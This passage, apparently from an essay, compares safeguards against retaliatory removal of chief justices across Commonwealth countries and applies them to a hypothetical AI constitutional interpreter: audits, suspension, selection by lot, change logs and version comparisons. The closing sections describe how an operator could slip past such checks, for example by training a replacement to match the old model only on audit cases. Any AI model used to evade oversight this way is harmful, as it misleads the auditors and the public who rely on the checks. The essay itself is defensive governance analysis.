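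Comparing the interpreter with other models would not reveal a bias that they all share. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about legally reasonable amounts. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less and favoured the government more. The median answer for how long it is reasonable to detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days among models and 10 days among people. For the wait before a criminal trial, the median was 12 weeks among models and 6 weeks among people. The models had to give a number without reasoning or facts about a case, so they might do better in a real dispute.

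The best contrary evidence comes from *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026). Arbel and Hoffman hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Ordinary people succeeded about half the time, lawyers 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. This suggests that models can be more consistent and more accurate than lawyers at working out what a text's writers wanted.

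The models' success rate fell to about 60 per cent when the contracting parties had chosen something unusual, though the models still did better than people. Founding texts may contain many such choices, because people often write a constitution to break with what came before. In response to earlier work by Arbel and Hoffman, Grimmelmann and colleagues had objected that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth to test against. Hiding a known term answers that objection for contracts, but not for constitutional questions that the drafters never foresaw or left vague because they could not agree.

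### The danger of an interpreter nobody can replace

Giving nobody the power to replace an AI interpreter would prevent abuse of that power, but it could leave the interpreter's errors uncorrected. A human judge who misreads the constitution eventually retires, and a successor can correct the mistake. An AI interpreter could repeat the same error for as long as someone kept the machines running, and the technology that *AGI and Lock-in* describes could make that a very long time. In the worked example, one interpreter in twenty was unfaithful, and without a power of replacement it would stay in place.

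Amending the text might not help, because the interpreter would also decide what the amendment meant and whether it had passed correctly. An interpreter that misread the amendment clause could unintentionally block its own correction. Even a faithful interpreter can be wrong. If the first interpreter had the lean that Patel and colleagues found, people in detention would have a strong interest in replacing it.

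But those people would probably not control the replacement. Suppose an honest audit finds ten errors, five that hurt the government and five that help it. A government with the power to order corrections could fix the first five and postpone the rest. Every correction would be justified, and the interpreter would make fewer mistakes, but all its remaining errors would favour the government.

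## Safeguards against retaliatory removal, for judges and for an AI interpreter

A government that controls how a judge or an AI interpreter is corrected can exploit real faults for its own ends. But someone must be able to remove an interpreter that is corrupt or badly wrong. International standards try to prevent abuse while still allowing justified removals by regulating the procedure.

### What the standards require

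The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985) allow governments to suspend or remove judges only for incapacity or behaviour that makes them unfit for office, and give an accused judge the right to a fair hearing. Principle 20 also calls for independent review of the decision, but adds that this "may not apply" to decisions of the highest court or of a legislature in an impeachment. This exception leaves a large gap for chief justices, and it covers both the Sri Lankan parliament that removed Bandaranayake and the Philippine court that removed Sereno.

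In 1998, associations of Commonwealth parliamentarians, judges, lawyers and law teachers met at Latimer House in England and drew up guidelines. The guidelines require that a judge at risk of removal know the charges in full, have a lawyer, and face an "independent and impartial tribunal". Commonwealth heads of government adopted a shorter text in 2003. It calls only for "appropriate safeguards to ensure fairness" in removal hearings, a standard that a government can more easily claim to have met.

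The International Bar Association's *A Crisis of Legitimacy* applied such standards to Sri Lanka and recommended protections that Bandaranayake had almost entirely lacked. It urged the country to repeal Standing Order 78A and consider a new procedure with a presumption of innocence, rules of evidence and a standard of proof. People independent of the accusers would hear the case, in public if the judge wished, and the courts could review the result. It also recommended that a body independent of the president appoint senior judges.

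### Who decides in Commonwealth countries

*The Appointment, Tenure and Removal of Judges under Commonwealth Principles* (van Zyl Smit, 2015) compared the procedures of 48 jurisdictions as they stood in January 2015. Van Zyl Smit wrote it for the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law, a London research institute.

| Who decides on removal | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A tribunal formed for the case | 20 | Ghana, Malaysia |
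| Parliament | 16 | Sri Lanka, India |
| A permanent council | 10 | Pakistan |
| Parliament for some senior judges, a council for the rest | 2 | Nigeria, Rwanda |

None of the 48 let the government dismiss a judge by itself. *Removal of Judges in the Commonwealth* (Kanapathy and Salman, 2022) still describes the special tribunal as the most common method. But every row of the table includes a country where the removal or suspension of a chief justice caused a serious dispute, so the choice of body cannot be a sufficient safeguard.

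Tribunal procedures often favour the government when the accused is a chief justice. In 12 of the 20 tribunal jurisdictions, the chief justice or a judicial commission decides whether to start proceedings against a judge. When the accused is the chief justice, that decision generally passes to the government, except in Kenya.

Parliaments could remove at least some judges in 18 jurisdictions, counting the two mixed systems. Fourteen of these had an outside body to establish the facts, and 13 required either a special majority or the involvement of two chambers. Only Sri Lanka had neither protection.

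### Separating the accuser from the tribunal

All seven government members of Bandaranayake's committee had signed the charges against her, so a rule keeping accusers off the tribunal would have disqualified all of them. India has such a protection. Van Zyl Smit explains that two senior judges and a distinguished lawyer must find the charges proved before its parliament can vote. Sri Lanka's coalition would have had trouble persuading such a committee.

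The rule would have achieved less in Malaysia and Pakistan, where the accuser did not formally sit in judgment. Malaysia's constitution allowed judges from other Commonwealth countries onto the tribunal, but the government chose the members and included Salleh's likely successor. In Pakistan, three of the five council members allegedly stood to gain or held a grudge. The accuser therefore must have no part in choosing the tribunal either, and nobody in line for the judge's job should sit on it.

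Outsiders can help guard against retaliatory removal. Lord Mustill, a retired British law lord, chaired the tribunal that examined Trinidad and Tobago's chief justice, and it let the chief justice's lawyers question hostile witnesses at length. A permanent council has the advantage that nobody picks its members for a particular case, but a government knows in advance who they are and has time to win them over.

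Finding an impartial tribunal takes time and money, even when the judge really is unfit. That seems acceptable, provided that the judge cannot avoid a hearing by endlessly objecting to the tribunal's members.

### Keeping suspension out of the accuser's hands

A ban on suspension by the accuser would have changed more of these cases than any other rule. Chaudhry would have kept sitting in March 2007, and Salleh could have heard the appeal that threatened Mahathir. In Nepal, legislators would have gained very little by filing a motion they lacked the votes to pass. The ban would not have helped Bandaranayake, whom nobody suspended, or Sereno, who went on leave under pressure from colleagues.

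All 20 tribunal jurisdictions nevertheless allow suspension, and most give the power to whoever starts the proceedings. Van Zyl Smit quotes a British judge, Lord Carnwath, as saying that this can give a government "the whip hand" over the judiciary.

A complete ban does obvious harm if a judge is selling judgments. In the same speech (UK Supreme Court, 2014), Carnwath said that suspension protects the public but can be grossly unfair if it drags on. He gave the example of a senior judge who had recently returned to work after an inquiry found no wrongdoing.

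A reasonable compromise is to let independent judges order a suspension that lapses after a fixed period. Zambia shows why the deadline is needed. President Michael Sata sent several judges before a tribunal but gave it no rules of procedure, so it could not do its work, and the High Court eventually lifted their suspensions. A deadline would not have been enough for Karki, who had only five weeks left before retirement, so her protection depended on who could order the suspension.

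### Stated grounds and open hearings

Two of the charges against Bandaranayake concerned how her court had applied the rules on petitions. A rule that an honest legal ruling is never misconduct would have excluded them. Malaysia's government accused Salleh over speeches and a letter, and charges of that kind call for a high threshold for removal. In 2009 the Privy Council, a London court that still hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, considered the removal of Gibraltar's chief justice and held that a judge's failings must be serious enough to "destroy confidence" in the judge's ability to do the job.

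Broader grounds for removing judges make retaliation easier. Van Zyl Smit warned that a judge removed for incompetence might really have had too many cases or poor administrative support. Nine years later, Pakistan's parliament added "inefficiency" to the constitution as a ground for removal.

Clear grounds for removal give judges little protection against financial charges, which usually describe real misconduct if true. Openness helps more in these cases. If Ghana had published its committee's full report, outsiders could have compared Torkornoo's holiday expenses with the travel policy and with what earlier chief justices claimed. Fiji's constitution requires a tribunal to publish its report, and Kenya's law requires written reasons.

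Public hearings can also do harm. A junior magistrate might not dare to accuse a chief justice of harassment in front of cameras, and a false accusation can ruin an innocent judge. The United Nations principles therefore keep the first stage confidential unless the judge asks otherwise. Letting the judge choose an open hearing, as the International Bar Association's investigators recommended, protects the innocent but allows a guilty judge to choose secrecy. Publishing the reasons for the decision afterwards, without the names of vulnerable witnesses, would mostly solve that problem.

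### Review by judges without a stake

Judges in both Sri Lanka and Malaysia were willing to review a removal, but Rajapaksa's coalition ignored the Sri Lankan judges, and Malaysia's king suspended the Malaysian judges at the government's request. Domestic review therefore works only if the government obeys it.

Governments find it harder to punish foreign judges for how they rule on a removal. Five Commonwealth jurisdictions, including Jamaica and Mauritius, still send a tribunal's recommendation to remove a judge to the Privy Council, and Barbados sends it to the Caribbean Court of Justice. Kenya instead allows an appeal to its own Supreme Court. This works for most judges, but a chief justice would be appealing to colleagues, one of whom might want the post.

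A foreign court can also protect a judge only as far as its powers allow. According to Modern Ghana, the ECOWAS court left it to Ghana's courts to decide whether the committee's members had taken the required oaths. It also held that Ghana could proceed with the removal while the chief justice's case was pending, because no binding order required it to stop. A review that cannot delay removal may give a chief justice near retirement little more than an acknowledgment that the removal was wrong.

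The main drawback of review is that an unfit judge may stay in office longer, but review does not necessarily prevent removal. In the Gibraltar case and another from the Cayman Islands, the Privy Council disagreed with some of the tribunals' factual findings but still confirmed both removals.

### A supermajority

Van Zyl Smit recommends a two-thirds vote, or the involvement of both chambers, because either usually forces a government to find support outside its own party. But a two-thirds rule would not have saved Bandaranayake, because it would have required 150 votes and the coalition cast 155.

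Nepal, Nigeria and the Philippines already required a two-thirds vote to remove a chief justice, but opponents got around the requirement by using suspension in Nepal and Nigeria and a lawsuit in the Philippines. Such rules may still have deterred other governments from attempting impeachment, though there would be little evidence of this.

A special majority might work better inside the tribunal. If Pakistan's council had needed four votes out of five, the three members whom Chaudhry accused of bias could not have recommended his removal by themselves. A two-thirds requirement would also have prevented Sereno's removal, which eight of the fourteen voting judges supported.

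A high threshold also protects bad judges with enough political friends. Stone and Saunders report that only one of the four best-known Australian attempts to investigate and possibly remove a judge ended in removal. That may mean Australia's judges are mostly honest, or that the procedure is too hard to use.

### A successor the accuser cannot choose

According to van Zyl Smit's figures, the government alone chose the chief justice in about half of the Commonwealth jurisdictions. A government gains less from removing a chief justice if it cannot choose the successor. Rajapaksa would have had less reason to remove Bandaranayake if he could not have replaced her with his own adviser.

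Automatic promotion by seniority is the simplest alternative, but it gives the next judge in line a reason to want the chief justice removed. In Sri Lanka that judge was Tilakawardane, the committee's first witness. A ban on promoting anyone who had judged or testified in the removal case would have excluded her, as well as Hamid in Malaysia and the Philippine judges who voted against Sereno and later held her post. The ban could also leave a small court short of candidates.

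An independent appointments body avoids this, but it can stop working, as Sri Lanka's Constitutional Council did in 2005.

This safeguard would have been weak in Nepal, where Karki was about to retire. It also would not stop a government from moving cases to another court. Some constitutions, such as that of the Bahamas, forbid abolishing a judge's office while someone holds it, but such a rule would not have stopped Pakistan's 27th Amendment, which took away the judges' most important cases without abolishing their offices.

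### When the procedure is not enough

Ghana followed most of its written procedure, but court challenges to the removal continued for another ten months. Ghanaian Times' *Supreme Court throws out four cases challenging Chief Justice Torkonoo’s Removal* (2026) describes the last ruling, in July 2026, as the end of the legal challenge within Ghana. But the four suits in the Supreme Court challenged the process, and the regional court would not weigh the evidence, so neither court settled what the public would most want to know, whether Torkonoo's conduct deserved removal.

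A ruler can also abandon the procedure. In November 2007 Musharraf suspended the constitution, and no rule about tribunals or voting could have stopped him. Chaudhry returned to office only after Musharraf's political defeat, sixteen months after the suspension. The rules still gave the restored court a legal basis for undoing what Musharraf had done.

### What carries over to an AI interpreter

Most of these safeguards would apply to an AI interpreter with some changes. Whoever reports a fault should not choose the auditor, and the charter should define a serious fault before anyone alleges one. An adverse ruling alone should not count as a serious fault, since it is weak evidence that the interpreter is unfaithful. If the audit finds several errors, the operator should correct them together, so that the government cannot limit the corrections to errors that hurt it.

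An AI interpreter should need to be suspended less often than a judge. A judge under investigation can intimidate witnesses or destroy papers, but auditors can test a copy of the interpreter while the original keeps working. If there is evidence of tampering, the operator could restore the last copy that independent auditors approved, so the accuser would have no opportunity to install an interim model.

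Because the interpreter is software, the charter could also let the old one finish every case that was pending when someone proposed to replace it, a protection that a court cannot easily offer. A president who wanted a different answer on term limits would then gain nothing by replacing the interpreter after the case had begun. Pakistan's 27th Amendment did the reverse and sent pending constitutional cases to the new court. The drawback is that a faulty interpreter would still decide its pending cases, so human judges would need the power to correct its worst mistakes.

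Human judges should also review the replacement. The new interpreter should never rule on whether its own installation was lawful, because that would create the same conflict of interest that Peiris's choice of judges created in Sri Lanka.

Requiring a supermajority to replace an AI interpreter would make abuse more difficult, but it would also make genuine errors in the interpreter harder to correct. Those errors could persist indefinitely because software, unlike a judge, has no retirement date. Requiring the supermajority only to install a new system, and not to restore a previously approved version, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

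### Choosing the successor by lot

An accuser who can test candidates privately before choosing a successor is much more likely to get a favourable one. Suppose there are ten candidates, and each has a 20 per cent chance of favouring the accuser on the disputed question, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the accuser has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one who does. If the successor is drawn at random, the chance of a favourable one is only 20 per cent.

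Real candidates would probably not be independent, because several might come from the same company or have been trained on much the same text. Suppose the ten belong to a smaller number of families, and models in the same family always agree.

| Independent families among the ten | Chance with a free choice | Chance with a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% |
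| 1 | 20% | 20% |

If all ten candidates come from a single family, there is a 20 per cent chance that they all favour the accuser, and then no method of selection can help. This worry is realistic, because the models that Patel and colleagues tested shared a lean towards the government on some questions. So although similar candidates give the accuser less to choose from, that is not a good reason to prefer them.

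Variety among models becomes an advantage if several decide together. If three independent models are drawn at random and decide by majority, the accuser's chance of success falls to about 10 per cent. If the accuser chooses the three, it rises to 62 per cent. With three models from one family, the chance is 20 per cent again, however they are chosen.

An accuser who chose the ten candidates for the draw after testing them could fill the list with favourable ones, so somebody else must set the list and the models' instructions in advance. The accuser must also be prevented from drawing repeatedly. A government that could find a fault in each unwelcome successor would have a 49 per cent chance of getting a favourable one within three draws, and an 89 per cent chance within ten.

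### Change logs and comparisons of rulings

An operator can change an interpreter without announcing it, so the charter could require a public log of every change to the model or its instructions, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. Software engineers routinely keep similar records. With such a log, journalists would not have had to reconstruct the changes to Grok from its old prompts.

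A dishonest operator could omit a change. To make that harder, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of the approved files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Independent inspectors would still have to check that the system answering questions was running those files. They could tell from the fingerprint that retraining had changed the model, but not how its rulings would differ.

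Before a replacement AI interpreter took effect, auditors could give the old and new versions the same cases and publish every disagreement. They would need to repeat each question several times, since a model's answers can vary even when its software hasn't changed.

The usefulness of this comparison would depend on the cases chosen. Suppose one in a thousand past disputes concerned term limits, and the new version differed from the old one only on those. A random sample of 1,000 cases would miss the change about 37 per cent of the time. Even if the sample caught one such case, the operator could truthfully report 99.9 per cent agreement. The comparison should therefore include the questions currently in dispute, with each side submitting some of the cases. The operator should not see the cases in advance, because it could then train the new version to match the old one on the test and differ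 elsewhere.

Nobody is known to have tried any of these measures, including the random draw and the rule on pending cases, on an AI system with authority over a constitution. Independent tribunals and outside appeals have at least been used with human judges, with mixed results.

All of these safeguards would also need people outside the government's control. If the operator held the only copy of the old interpreter, a ruler who suspended the charter could have that copy deleted. Giving copies to several custodians, including some abroad, would let a later government restore the interpreter, but would not make the ruler obey it in the meantime.
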